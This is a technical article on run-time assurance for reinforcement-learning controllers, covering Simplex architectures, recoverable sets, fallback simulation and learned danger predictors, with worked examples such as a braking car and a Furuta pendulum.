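# Runtime monitors that restrict learning agents to behaviour validated in simulation

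## Learning agents, simulators and runtime monitors

A runtime monitor is a component that checks a controller during operation and can block, change or replace its actions. Engineers use one when they cannot verify the controller itself to the required standard, often because it learned its behaviour instead of following rules they wrote. Such a learning agent may drive a car, fly an aircraft or move a robot, and engineers usually train it and run most of its tests in a simulator. The monitor lets the agent act within an operating envelope, meaning the states and conditions in which those tests found its behaviour acceptable and from which a simple, trusted fallback controller could still recover the machine. The monitor overrides the agent at the edge of this envelope. Engineers call the practice run-time assurance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues,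 2021) describes it as the emerging dominant approach to enforcing safety in real autonomous systems, with uses from road vehicles and walking robots to aircraft and spacecraft.

Many of these agents come from reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error. At each step the agent receives the state of its surroundings (for a car, perhaps its speed and the gap to the car ahead), takes an action, and gets a reward, a number that its designers set up to be high when things go well. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and training adjusts it to make the expected total reward as large as possible. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI*, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2022) explain why training on a real machine is a problem for "model-free" methods, which build no model of the surroundings. These methods need a great many samples, and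 the agent has to try unsafe behaviour to learn that it is unsafe.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, trained a small neural network, with 769 adjustable numbers, to balance a Furuta pendulum, a rod that swings freely from the end of a motor-driven arm. A simulated attempt lasted at most 1,000 steps of 4 milliseconds and stopped early if the rod tipped 20 degrees from the vertical or the arm drifted 45 degrees. The reward for each step was 1 − 0.1|u|, where u is the command to the motor. The team used an evolutionary search instead of the usual reinforcement-learning updates, with 50 networks in each of 250 generations. At one attempt per network, that makes 12,500 attempts, and a real car could not be allowed to fail repeatedly over that many drives.

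A simulator can run millions of tests, but each test covers only the situation it contains. As Könighofer and colleagues point out, tests can reveal failures but cannot show that none remain. Hobbs and colleagues cite a commercial aviation threshold under which designers may treat a failure as extremely improbable if it occurs no more than once in a billion flight hours. One aircraft would need about 114,000 years of continuous flight to log that many hours. Simulated hours are easier to accumulate, but they count only so far as the simulator resembles the world. Designers can instead try to prove mathematically that the network behaves correctly, but Hobbs and colleagues find that the complexity of learned controllers often rules out a rigorous guarantee. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) still identifies a gap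 that neither testing nor verification closes, because open environments keep producing situations that nobody anticipated. This gap is the reason for restricting the agent while it runs.

### One control cycle

Run-time assurance can be described as a function that takes the current state x and the agent's desired action u_des, and returns u_act, the action the machine will carry out. Hobbs and colleagues give the function two aims in strict order. The first is to keep the system safe, and the second is to keep u_act as close to u_des as safety allows. This definition applies whether u_des comes from a neural network, a conventional program or a human pilot.

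Nesti and colleagues built such a system around their real pendulum. They used a hypervisor, a program that divides one computer into isolated virtual machines, to split the controlling board in two. The network runs under Linux on one side. The other, trusted side runs a small real-time operating system and handles the sensors, the motor output, the monitor and the fallback controller. The network can therefore reach the motor only through the trusted side.

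Every 4 milliseconds, a control task on the trusted side reads the angles of the arm and the rod. It sends the network the state, which consists of the two angles and their rates of change. The network computes a motor command and writes it to a mailbox. Meanwhile, the control task calculates the fallback controller's command. This takes very little computation because the fallback is a linear rule that multiplies the deviation from the balanced position by fixed gains.

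The monitor then chooses which of the two commands reaches the motor. It runs every 2 milliseconds, at a higher priority than anything else on that side. It checks an instability index, which is 0 when the rod stands balanced and 1 at the edge of the calculated region from which the fallback controller can rebalance it. It also checks whether the mailbox holds a fresh command, because Linux does not strictly guarantee timing. If the index is below 1 and the command is fresh, the monitor passes the network's command to the motor. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over until the index drops below 0.1, a margin that keeps the two controllers from switching back and forth.

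In the run that Nesti and colleagues illustrate, a strong push unsettled the pendulum, the network drove it further towards instability, and the monitor switched to the fallback controller. That controller steadied the rod, and the network resumed. The checks took very little time, with the index never taking more than 0.4 microseconds to compute across 10,000 samples. The slowest full round trip, including the network, took 3.976 of the available 4 milliseconds, so the freshness check seems well worth having.

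Nesti and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor checks only the current state, so a bad command could in principle carry the pendulum past the point of recovery before the next check. A strict guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. They left this prediction out to save computing time, arguing that their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious and that the problem never arose in their experiments. The omission is reasonable for a pendulum, but in an aircraft it would leave a gap in the safety case.

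### From Simplex to run-time assurance

The arrangement originated in factory control software that involved no learning. In the 1990s, a group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute wanted to replace control software in plants that could not afford to stop. In *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995) describe a plant that rejected a proven process improvement because the last change to its control code had halted production. The standard protection, running identical copies of a program that vote on each output, made the problem worse through what they call the upgrade paradox. If a minority of the copies are upgraded, the vote cancels the improvement, but if the majority are, one bug takes the system down. Their Simplex architecture let two controllers behave differently as long as both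 met the same safety requirements, with a trusted one ready to take over. In a demonstration, audience members rewrote a pendulum's control software while it ran and inserted whatever bugs they liked, and the pendulum stayed under control.

Lui Sha made the general case in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* reproduce its reliability model, in which a program of complexity C, built with effort E, works correctly over a given period with probability e^(−C/E). With a complexity of 1 and a total effort of 10, a single team that uses all the effort reaches e^(−0.1), about 0.90. If three teams divide the effort equally, each program reaches only e^(−0.3), about 0.74, and a majority vote among the three is right about 83 per cent of the time, which is worse than the single program. With much more total effort the vote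 becomes more reliable than the single program, but only if the three programs fail independently, and no known method can assure that. Sha concluded that reliability depends less on diversity than on having one simple core that can guarantee the critical functions by itself.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with sorting. Suppose an engineer can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. The engineer can still use the fast program if a verified routine prevents it from altering the items and checks that its output is in order, and if the slow program takes over when the output is wrong or late. Control is harder because often nobody can tell whether a steering command is "correct". A monitor can instead check whether the fallback controller could still recover the machine after the command is carried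 out. If it might not be able to, Simplex rejects the command; otherwise, in Sha's words, "we give it the benefit of doubt". Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the region that the secondary one can stabilise.

The designers must still verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, that the simple part runs on time, and that it works correctly despite every fault they have assumed. They do not have to verify that the complex controller is correct, which is why the scheme suits learning agents so well. Foo's slides already list neural networks among the technologies for the high-performance side.

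Aviation engineers developed the idea into a discipline. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace its development through two studies. A 2013 study at the US Air Force Research Laboratory used the name run time assurance, and a 2015 study by Schierman and colleagues extended the method from a single control loop to several levels of flight control and planning, with more than one fallback. The standards body ASTM published a first standard on the method for unmanned aircraft in 2017. Its successor, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), offers run-time assurance as an alternative to assurance at design time, includes a machine-learning autopilot among its worked examples, and allows upgrades of the unassured function after certification.

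According to Nagarajan and colleagues, the monitor and the fallback controller must instead meet the assurance level that the job would have required of the complex function. Every point where that function is to operate also needs a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a fallback that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, the designer has to supply it or forbid operation at that point.

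The pattern has since spread beyond steering commands. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) applies it to perception, the software that interprets sensor data, and the *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) checks whether a high-level order would leave a vehicle able to complete its mission. The pattern still depends on the fallback. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) used Simplex to guard a mobile robot whose controller had learned by imitation. They note that the learned controller's freedom depends on how tightly engineers can certify the region that the fallback can handle. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how the machine responds, so a fallback designed for the undamaged machine may no longer work.

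### Penalties, logs and overrides

Designers can also try to build safety into the agent itself. They may subtract a penalty from the reward for dangerous behaviour, or train under constraints, with a separate safety signal that the policy has to balance against performance. Both methods change what the agent tends to do. In the pendulum, a low-stakes example, the reward term −0.1|u| penalises large motor commands during training, but nothing prevents the finished network from issuing one. Könighofer and colleagues find that penalties reduce the risk of violations after training, but that an added restriction is needed to keep the agent safe while it is still exploring. They find that constrained training also gives no guarantee during learning. A monitor limits the effect of the agent's tendencies without changing them. Zheng and colleagues describe this as separating "capability" from "authority":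 the agent supplies the capability, but has authority only while the conditions for trusting it are met. The two approaches can be combined, and Hobbs and colleagues warn against using a monitor to excuse an agent that nobody has confidence in.

A monitor must also be able to intervene, because detecting a failure does not prevent it. The pendulum's computer runs a task that sends the state to a web page every 10 milliseconds, and that task would record a fall without preventing it. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues opens with a more serious case. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A cockpit warning called out the altitude and then the command to pull up, and the instructor, watching from another aircraft, radioed three times for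 the student to recover, but the student was unconscious and could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the Air Force had begun fitting in late 2014, rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The unverified controller in this case was a human, but a learning agent's monitor likewise needs authority over the controls if it is to work when nobody can respond to an alarm. Some monitors use that authority to switch controllers, as this system did, and others adjust the agent's action only as far as safety requires.

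### Frozen agents and agents that keep learning

How much a simulator test can establish also depends on whether the agent keeps learning in service. Engineers may freeze the policy after training, so that the agent in operation is the one they tested, or they may let it go on learning. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* calls these "learned" and "learning" AI and calls for separate assurance methods for them. Urban Air Mobility News quotes the agency as saying that designers can assure a learned system during design and validation. *FAA lays out 'roadmap' for AI safety in aircraft*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, highlights the agency's warning that a learning system may adapt in ways that weaken its original safety profile. European regulators have also been cautious. Their first proposal on AI in aviation covered supervised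 and unsupervised learning, which both work from collected data, and left reinforcement learning to a later extension, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

Hobbs and colleagues stress that engineers need not verify the safety mechanism again when the primary controller changes, because the mechanism does not rely on that controller. The agent's simulation tests, however, cover only the policy that was tested, so they no longer apply once that policy changes.

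How much protection a monitor gives depends first on where its safety envelope lies. Nesti and colleagues derived the pendulum's envelope from known equations of motion and a linear fallback controller, but for a rover that drives down a corridor among obstacles they used a cruder envelope, which can limit speed and distance from nearby objects. Protection also depends on whether the monitor can detect the agent leaving the envelope in time to act, even in a situation the simulator never contained. Finally, it depends on whether simulation and the little data that exists on dangerous situations justify trusting either the envelope or the detector. Hobbs and colleagues warn that guarantees derived from a model are invalid when the real system deviates significantly from it. Nesti and colleagues tested the pendulum's envelope by varying the simulated pendulum's parameters by 5 per cent and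 sampling states along the boundary, and found none from which the fallback controller failed. They add that such sampling cannot give an absolute guarantee and may become infeasible for systems with many more than the pendulum's four state variables.

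## What a safe operating envelope is and how simulation yields one

A monitor protects a machine only if it steps in while the fallback controller can still prevent harm. Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its fallback controller can only brake. In simulation, the brakes slow the car by 6 m/s every second. Stopping from speed v at a constant deceleration a takes a distance of v²/2a, which here is 400/12, or 33.3 metres. At a gap of 30 metres the car has done no harm yet, but even with immediate full braking it will hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s.

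### The sets and the trigger boundary

The safe set contains every state in which no harm is occurring. For the car, that means any gap above zero. The recoverable set contains the states from which the fallback controller can keep the machine in the safe set from then on. At 20 m/s, that means a gap above 33.3 metres. Speed is part of the state, so the minimum gap changes with it. At 10 m/s, it is only 8.3 metres.

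A monitor that waited until the 33.3-metre mark would act too late. If 0.25 seconds pass between the measurement and the first effect of the brakes, the car covers another 5 metres at full speed and would hit the obstacle at 7.7 m/s. The monitor therefore has to act at 38.3 metres, which is the trigger boundary. This figure assumes that the agent holds its speed during the delay. If the agent instead accelerated at 3 m/s², the boundary would move out to 41.0 metres, and a designer who cannot rule out such acceleration should use the larger figure.

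The validated region, which comes from test records, covers the states and conditions in which simulation runs of a particular policy turned out acceptably. If the engineers never ran the policy above 15 m/s, the car at 20 m/s is outside this region at any distance. The operating envelope, where the agent may act, should ideally lie inside both the trigger boundary and the validated region.

| | What it means | Car at 20 m/s | What it depends on |
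|---|---|---|---|
| Safe set | No harm is occurring now | Gap above 0 m | The definition of harm |
| Recoverable set | The fallback can keep the machine safe from here on | Gap above 33.3 m | The fallback and the model of the machine |
| Trigger boundary | The monitor intervenes here | Gap of 38.3 m | The same, plus the delay and what the agent may do during it |
| Validated region | Tests of this policy went acceptably | Whatever the runs covered | The policy, the simulator and the choice of runs |

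The literature uses these terms inconsistently, which makes the sets easy to confuse. Hobbs and colleagues call the safe set the "constraint set" and use "safe set" for the recoverable set. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, define a safe set by a condition on the current state and then require the controller to keep the machine inside it. The controller can do this only if the set is recoverable, and Guerrier and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not know the size of the largest suitable set in advance.

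*Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) distinguishes these sets for a mobile phone network in which a learned controller shifts load between cells. The state is each cell's deviation from its target load, scaled so that a deviation of 1 means overload. The safe set allows deviations up to x_max, the recoverable set up to r, and the trigger set, within which the monitor does not intervene, up to τ, with τ ≤ r ≤ x_max. Al-Eryani says a common error in applied run-time assurance is to treat the recoverable set as the whole safe set, so that a monitor waits for the edge of the safe set and is "late by construction".

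In the network, the recoverable set and the safe set coincide if the fallback is strong enough. Without correction, a deviation grows by a factor ρ at each step, so at the edge of the safe set the fallback must cancel a growth of (ρ − 1)x_max. The recoverable set is smaller than the safe set exactly when the fallback's largest correction is less than that. With x_max at 1, the fallback needs a correction of 0.08 per step in the milder of Al-Eryani's two networks, where ρ is 1.08, and 0.48 in the other, where ρ is 1.48. For a car, the recoverable set is smaller however strong the brakes are, because they act on its speed and the gap keeps shrinking until the speed reaches zero.

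### Why looking further ahead does not help

A designer can easily make this error while believing the monitor is cautious. A common type of monitor simulates the agent's next few seconds and intervenes only if the predicted path becomes unsafe. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows how this fails, using a machine with three states. In the starting state, the fallback can hold the machine indefinitely. The agent's action moves it to a middle state, which is still safe, but from there both the agent and the fallback lead to a crash. A monitor that checks one step ahead classifies the middle state as safe and lets the agent proceed.

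Predicting further ahead does not solve the problem, because a counterexample can always include more harmless-looking states between the middle state and the crash. In simulations of vehicles following a leader, Miller and colleagues found realistic cases where look-ahead monitors of this type allowed safety violations.

The monitor lets the agent act only if the next state lies in the recoverable set, and otherwise uses the fallback. A short induction proves that the machine never leaves this set, whatever the agent attempts. The machine starts in the set. Whenever the agent acts, the monitor has checked that the next state is in the set, and whenever the fallback acts, the definition of the set guarantees the same.

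### Invariance

This proof relies on invariance. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the two standard definitions. A set is forward invariant under a particular controller if every path that starts in the set never leaves it. A set is control invariant if at least one controller, working within the machine's physical limits, would make it forward invariant, so this second property does not depend on which controller the designer chooses.

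The car's recoverable set passes both tests. With d for the gap, the condition d ≥ v²/12 is the same as h(d, v) = 12d − v² ≥ 0. Hobbs and colleagues derive this formula for a car approaching a wall, using a deceleration of 1 where this example uses 6. Under full braking, d falls at the rate v and v falls at the rate 6, so h changes at the rate −12v + 12v, which is zero. A car that begins to brake with h at or above zero keeps that value until it stops, so the set is forward invariant under full braking, and control invariant because such a controller exists. If the real brakes were weaker than the modelled ones, h would fall during braking and the proof would fail. If the agent holds its speed at 20 m/s, h falls by 240 every second, so a car 50 metres away, where h is 200, reaches the edge of the recoverable set in 0.83 seconds.

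The safe set is not control invariant, since no permitted braking saves the car at 30 metres. Its largest control invariant part, called the viability kernel, contains every state from which some controller could keep the car safe. Because this car cannot steer, full braking can save it from every state in the kernel. The recoverable set depends on the fallback controller. A gentler fallback that braked at 3 m/s² would need 66.7 metres to stop, so it could not save the car at gaps between 33.3 and 66.7 metres, although full braking could.

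### Simulating the fallback from the current state

For most machines, the recoverable set cannot be written in one line of algebra. Singletary and colleagues use a monitor that tests only the machine's current state, by simulating what would happen if the fallback took over now, so they don't have to describe the whole set. They later flew the method on a modified F-16.

Let h(x) be the safety margin in state x, zero or positive inside the safe set and negative outside it. If there are several limits, such as an altitude floor, an altitude ceiling and a boundary on the map, h is the smallest of the separate margins. Let φ(θ, x) be the state that the simulated machine reaches θ seconds after the fallback takes over in x. Ideally the monitor would confirm that h(φ(θ, x)) never becomes negative, but it cannot simulate an unlimited future. The designer therefore supplies a small end set within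 the safe set, where the fallback can demonstrably hold the machine for good, and a margin h_b that is zero or positive inside it. The monitor simulates T seconds and calculates

h_I(x) = min{ the smallest h(φ(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T, h_b(φ(T, x)) }.

A result of zero or more means that the simulated machine stays safe for T seconds and finishes in the end set, where it can remain safe. The states that pass this test form a set that is forward invariant under the fallback, because a moment later the machine is slightly further along the same path. Its new simulation is the rest of the old one plus a short stretch inside the end set, so it also passes.

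For the car, h is the gap, and the end set is a standstill short of the obstacle. h_b is the remaining gap if the car has stopped and a negative number if it is still moving. With T at 4 seconds and a starting gap of 50 metres, the simulated car stops after 3.3 seconds with 16.7 metres to spare, so h_I is 16.7. From 30 metres, it stops 3.3 metres past the front of the obstacle, so h_I is negative. A shorter horizon makes the monitor more conservative but does not make it unsafe. If T were 2 seconds, the simulation from 50 metres would end with the car 22 metres from the obstacle and still moving at 8 m/s, so the monitor would reject the starting state even though the fallback could have stopped the car in time.

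Other machines need other end sets. Hobbs and colleagues suggest a circling pattern for a fixed-wing aircraft, which cannot stop in the air, and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Singletary and colleagues used a level 180-degree turn as the aircraft's fallback, with the completed turn as its end. Designers can also choose how much work to do in advance, because a larger end set allows a shorter simulation. If the end set is the whole envelope, as with the pendulum's precalculated region in the experiment by Nesti and colleagues, no simulation is necessary. Nearly everything depends on the simulation when the end set is a single resting point.

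Longer simulations take more computing time, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the predicted path can also become more sensitive to noise as it lengthens. They also point out that a computer checks the path only at separate points, so the machine could leave the safe set between two of them. For example, a car at 20 m/s travels 2 metres in a tenth of a second, so a simulation with 0.1-second steps could miss a narrow forbidden strip. They consider the approximation good enough for most purposes. Where it is not, designers can use shorter steps or a slightly smaller safe set. An advantage of simulation is that when the machine changes, designers only have to update the simulation's parameters, whereas a precalculated set has to be calculated again.

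### Why exact reachability breaks down in many dimensions

The simulated fallback answers a narrower question than a designer might like. It establishes whether one particular manoeuvre would save the machine, and so it can miss states that a better manoeuvre would save. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the standard exact method, considers every manoeuvre. It treats safety as a game between the controller and a disturbance such as wind, and assigns each state x at time step k a value V(x, k), which is the worst margin the machine will meet if both sides play as well as they can. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, write the rule as

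V(x, k) = min{ ℓ(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x, u, d), k + 1) }.

Here ℓ is the current margin, u the control, d the disturbance, and f(x, u, d) the next state. The current value V is the smaller of the current margin and the best value the controller can guarantee at the next step under the worst disturbance. The solver starts at the final step, where V equals ℓ, and works backwards. States with a positive value are the ones that some controller can keep safe until the final step.

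To apply the rule at one state, the solver needs the values of all the states that might come next, so in practice it stores V on a grid covering every combination of the state variables. In *ConDR*, Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026) calculated the exact answer for two aircraft on a collision course using a grid with 81 points along each of three dimensions, or 531,441 points in total. The largest system in their study, a quadrotor drone, has 13 state variables, and an equally fine grid for it would have about 6 × 10²⁴ points. Exact methods can handle larger systems when the machine's equations split into independent parts, but many machines' equations do not. The simulated fallback fixes the manoeuvre in advance, so it does not have to search over controls and needs only one path per check.

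Neural networks can replace the grid, and Feng and colleagues trained them to approximate V on test problems with up to 80 dimensions. Givens and colleagues explain that the usual training method penalises errors in both directions equally, so the network may place its boundary too far out and label unsafe states as safe. They instead train the network towards a deliberately pessimistic solution, which never exceeds the true value and falls below it by at most ετ, where ε is a chosen margin and τ is the time remaining. Across four systems with 3 to 13 dimensions, this method labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than the two earlier methods they compared it with.

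The proof applies to the exact pessimistic solution, but a trained network only approximates it. The designer can shift the boundary to compensate for the network's largest error, but a finite number of samples gives only a probabilistic estimate of that error. This limitation matters more in a monitor than elsewhere, because a monitor that uses a neural network for its boundary loses some of the simplicity that Simplex depends on.

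### Envelopes from runs of the agent itself

Unlike these two methods, the other way to draw an envelope uses the agent, running it in the simulator many times and recording where it succeeds. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, built a validated region this way for a cart that balances a pole and for a quadrotor.

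They began with a small ellipsoid of states in which a simple linear controller is provably stable if a linear model of the machine is accurate. Next they trained a neural network on a set of scenarios, each consisting of a starting state in the ellipsoid and a sequence of disturbances. They then tested the network on newly drawn scenarios. If it broke a limit or performed worse than promised, they added the failed scenarios to the training set, trained again, and restarted the test. When a network passed, they lengthened one axis of the ellipsoid and repeated the procedure. If they couldn't find a network that passed in the larger region, they went back to the last network that had passed and stopped extending that axis.

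A pass showed, with at least 99 per cent confidence, that the chance of failure in a scenario drawn in the same way was at most 1 per cent. Take the simpler case of a fixed number of runs. If the true chance of failure were above 1 per cent, the chance of 459 successes in a row would be below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is slightly less than 1 per cent. Observing 459 successes in a row therefore rules out a failure rate above 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence.

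The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the original ellipsoid for the cart and 224.04 times as large for the quadrotor. These ratios differ so much because the method maximises volume, which grows quickly with the number of dimensions. The cart has four state variables and the quadrotor twelve, but the axes grew by about 57 per cent on average in both cases. The original ellipsoid also rests on a proof about a linear controller under a simplified model, while the final region rests on a statistical result about a neural network in a fuller simulator.

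Curcio and colleagues also tested four policies from more conventional reinforcement learning. In the cart's original, smaller region, these failed in 2.55 to 13.66 per cent of scenarios, although their training had converged to similar rewards. Average training reward is evidently a poor guide to where a policy is safe.

A region of this kind has limits as an operating envelope that a recoverable set does not. The tests covered a fixed number of time steps, and the method does not guarantee that the machine is still inside the region when they end, so the region may not be forward invariant. The 1 per cent is also an average over starting states drawn uniformly from the ellipsoid, and failures could be much more common in one part of it. If the machine often operates there, its real failure rate will be higher.

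The two approaches also rest on different assumptions. An envelope drawn by simulating the fallback depends on the fallback and the model of the machine. An envelope drawn from the agent's own runs depends on the simulator and the policy tested, and Curcio and colleagues limit their guarantee to the final policy that passed. The approaches complement each other because the first establishes where the fallback would work and the second establishes where the agent seldom needs it.

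### How an operational design domain differs

Car makers often describe an automated system's limits with an operational design domain, a list of conditions such as road type, weather and time of day. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the term arose in automotive safety for the conditions in which designers intend a driving system to operate safely, and its meaning is still unsettled. Some monitors check the state of the vehicle and its surroundings against design requirements, while others check the ranges and distributions of the data that reach a learned component. The same paper notes that specifying the conditions is difficult, and that engineers often turn to machine learning precisely because they cannot do so fully. *Operational Design Domain Monitoring and Augmentation for Autonomous Driving*, a University of Waterloo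 thesis, adds that existing research does not directly quantify the domain.

An operating envelope has to be quantitative because the monitor checks it many times a second. A car on a dry motorway in daylight may meet every condition in its design domain and still be too close to an obstacle to stop, for example 30 metres away at 20 m/s. It may also be outside the domain but in no danger, as when it is parked in a snowstorm. The design domain still sets the assumptions behind the envelope. The stopping distance of 33.3 metres holds only on surfaces where the brakes deliver 6 m/s², so a domain that includes wet roads needs either a separate envelope for them or a single envelope that allows for the worst surface in the domain.

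### Hard cases for the definitions

At 20 m/s and 25 metres from the obstacle, a car that can only brake will crash. If the agent can also steer, and has driven round such obstacles in thousands of simulated runs, the state is safe and even validated, but it is not recoverable for a fallback that only brakes. Miller and colleagues construct a similar case by altering their three-state machine so that the agent's action leads from the middle state back to the start, while the fallback's action still leads to a crash. The agent could move back and forth indefinitely without harm, but a monitor that enforces the recoverable set never allows it to move.

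In that machine the designer knows exactly what the agent will do in the middle state, but with a learned agent the designer has only test results. If the learned agent fails at 25 metres, the fallback can no longer prevent the crash. Miller and colleagues trained a network to decide when to switch controllers, and found that it often increased the agent's share of control by more than 50 per cent without a safety violation in the simulated scenarios. Their theorem guarantees safety only for an optimal switching policy, which training may not find. For a machine that could kill someone, it seems better to improve the fallback, for instance by enabling it to steer, than to let the agent operate where the fallback cannot help.

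A car may also enter an unrecoverable state through no fault of the agent or the monitor, for example if a load falls from a lorry 30 metres ahead. No action is then safe under the definitions, but the fallback should still brake, because an impact at 6.3 m/s has a tenth of the energy of one at 20 m/s.

The opposite case is a recoverable state that nobody has simulated with this agent. Suppose the gap is 60 metres and the obstacle is an overturned caravan, which was in none of the test runs. The fallback could stop the car with 26.7 metres to spare, so by the logic of Simplex the monitor can let the agent carry on until the next check. This is sound only if the unfamiliar feature does not affect the calculation. The caravan's shape does not affect the brakes, but it might mislead the sensor that measures the gap, and loose gravel on the road would change the braking distance. The recoverable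 set protects against unexpected behaviour by the agent when the model describes the world correctly. Designers also require validation because the model may be wrong in an untested situation.

The last case is a fallback with less control authority than the agent, meaning it can exert less force on the machine. Al-Eryani requires the fallback to have more authority, arguing that it otherwise "cannot undo what that policy did". This rule is stricter than the definitions require. If the car's agent could accelerate at 3 m/s² and its fallback could brake at only 2 m/s², the recoverable set would still exist, but it would begin at 100 metres. With the quarter-second delay and an agent that accelerates throughout it, the trigger boundary would be at 112.7 metres. A monitor using these figures would keep the car safe, although the agent would have little room to drive in traffic. The danger arises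 when the designer draws the boundary for a stronger fallback than the machine has.

In Al-Eryani's network simulation, an external disturbance causes the same failure. Devices placed extra load on one cell and reported it truthfully, so the monitor had accurate information. The fallback kept the network in the safe set with up to 2.0 additional sessions per period, but not with 5.0. The monitor had switched to the fallback correctly, but the fallback was too weak for the load. A recoverable set therefore needs a stated limit on the disturbances it allows for, because beyond that limit a correct and timely intervention may still fail.

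## Predicting that the agent is about to leave the envelope

An envelope defines where the monitor should intervene, but the monitor also has to detect in time that the agent is about to leave it. This is easiest for dangers that can be defined in advance, such as a collision, a fall or a flight outside permitted airspace. Designers can write a check for the danger, or label simulated runs by whether it occurred and train a predictor on them.

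### Formulas, forward simulation and learned predictors

The simplest monitor puts current measurements into a formula, such as the pendulum's instability index or 12d − v² for the car. Engineers can see exactly why such a check triggered, but it covers only the variables in the formula. For example, a formula for a stationary obstacle doesn't account for a car in the next lane that is about to cut in.

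A short forward simulation takes movement into account. The simplest version, time-to-collision, assumes that everyone keeps their present course and speed. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the obstacle, the car has 2.5 seconds. No fixed cutoff for this time suits every speed. With braking of 6 m/s² and a delay of 0.25 seconds, a monitor in a car travelling at v m/s must act v/12 + 0.25 seconds before the predicted impact. That is 1.1 seconds at 10 m/s, 1.9 at 20 m/s and 2.75 at 30 m/s, so a two-second cutoff would be needlessly early in town and too late on a motorway. Simulating the fallback controller avoids this problem because the simulated braking distance depends on speed.

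A learned predictor is trained on recorded runs to estimate danger, and can use warning signs that nobody wrote into a formula. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) compared one with simpler checks on Baidu's Apollo driving software in the CARLA simulator. Their predictor, a small neural network, takes ten frames of output from Apollo's perception, prediction, planning and control modules and estimates the risk of a collision within three seconds. The simpler checks included time-to-collision and Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules for minimum distances ahead and to the side. The team set each method's threshold to raise an alarm in about 5 per cent of safe frames.

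In a highway scenario with vehicles cutting in, the predictor flagged 47.0 per cent of the frames in the last three seconds before a collision. The distance rules flagged 31.8 per cent and time-to-collision 23.1 per cent. At an intersection without protected turns, the figures were 76.3, 26.9 and 21.6 per cent. Errors in Apollo's perception, which supplied the vehicle positions for both simpler methods, may explain part of the difference. For the collisions it detected, the predictor gave an average warning of 2.31 seconds on the highway and 2.48 seconds at the intersection, about a second more than time-to-collision. By the formula above, 2.31 seconds would be enough for the car at 20 m/s but not at 30 m/s. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their three-second horizon does not guarantee enough time to intervene.

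False alarms are a serious drawback. Each highway test run contained about 537 safe frames, so a 5 per cent rate means roughly 27 false alarms per run. When the team lowered the target to 1 per cent, the share of dangerous highway frames that the predictor flagged fell to 17.6 per cent. Retraining the predictor on scenarios it got wrong, found by searching the simulator, raised the share at the 5 per cent target from 47.0 to 53.9 per cent. A designer who has a reliable formula should therefore keep it as the trigger boundary and use a learned predictor to add earlier warnings.

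### How SMARLA works

*SMARLA* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif et al., 2023) presents a predictor for agents that use Q-learning, a type of reinforcement learning in which the agent gives each available action a Q-value. This value estimates the total reward the agent will receive if it takes that action now and acts as well as it can afterwards. The predictor uses only Q-values, so it works the same way whether the agent's input is a camera image or a list of speeds.

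SMARLA first sorts the agent's states into groups. It divides each Q-value by a chosen width d and rounds up, then groups states whose results match for every action. In a highway-driving problem with d set to 0.2, Q-values of 1.05 and 1.15 both become 6, while 1.25 becomes 7. This reduced 115,730 states to 136 groups.

Zolfagharian and colleagues then ran the trained agent in simulation and labelled each run, or episode, as safe or unsafe. For the driving problem they collected 4,000 episodes, 222 of them unsafe. They turned each episode into a list with a 1 for every group the agent had visited and a 0 for every group it had not. They then trained a random forest on these lists. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data, and its estimate is the average of the trees' estimates.

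In operation, SMARLA updates the list at every time step, and the forest estimates the probability that the episode will end in a violation. SMARLA then calculates a 95 per cent confidence interval, p ± 1.96σ/√m, where p is the average and σ the standard deviation of the estimates from m trees. It raises an alarm when the upper end of the interval reaches 50 per cent. For example, with 100 trees, an average of 45 per cent and a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the interval runs from 39 to 51 per cent, so the alarm goes off.

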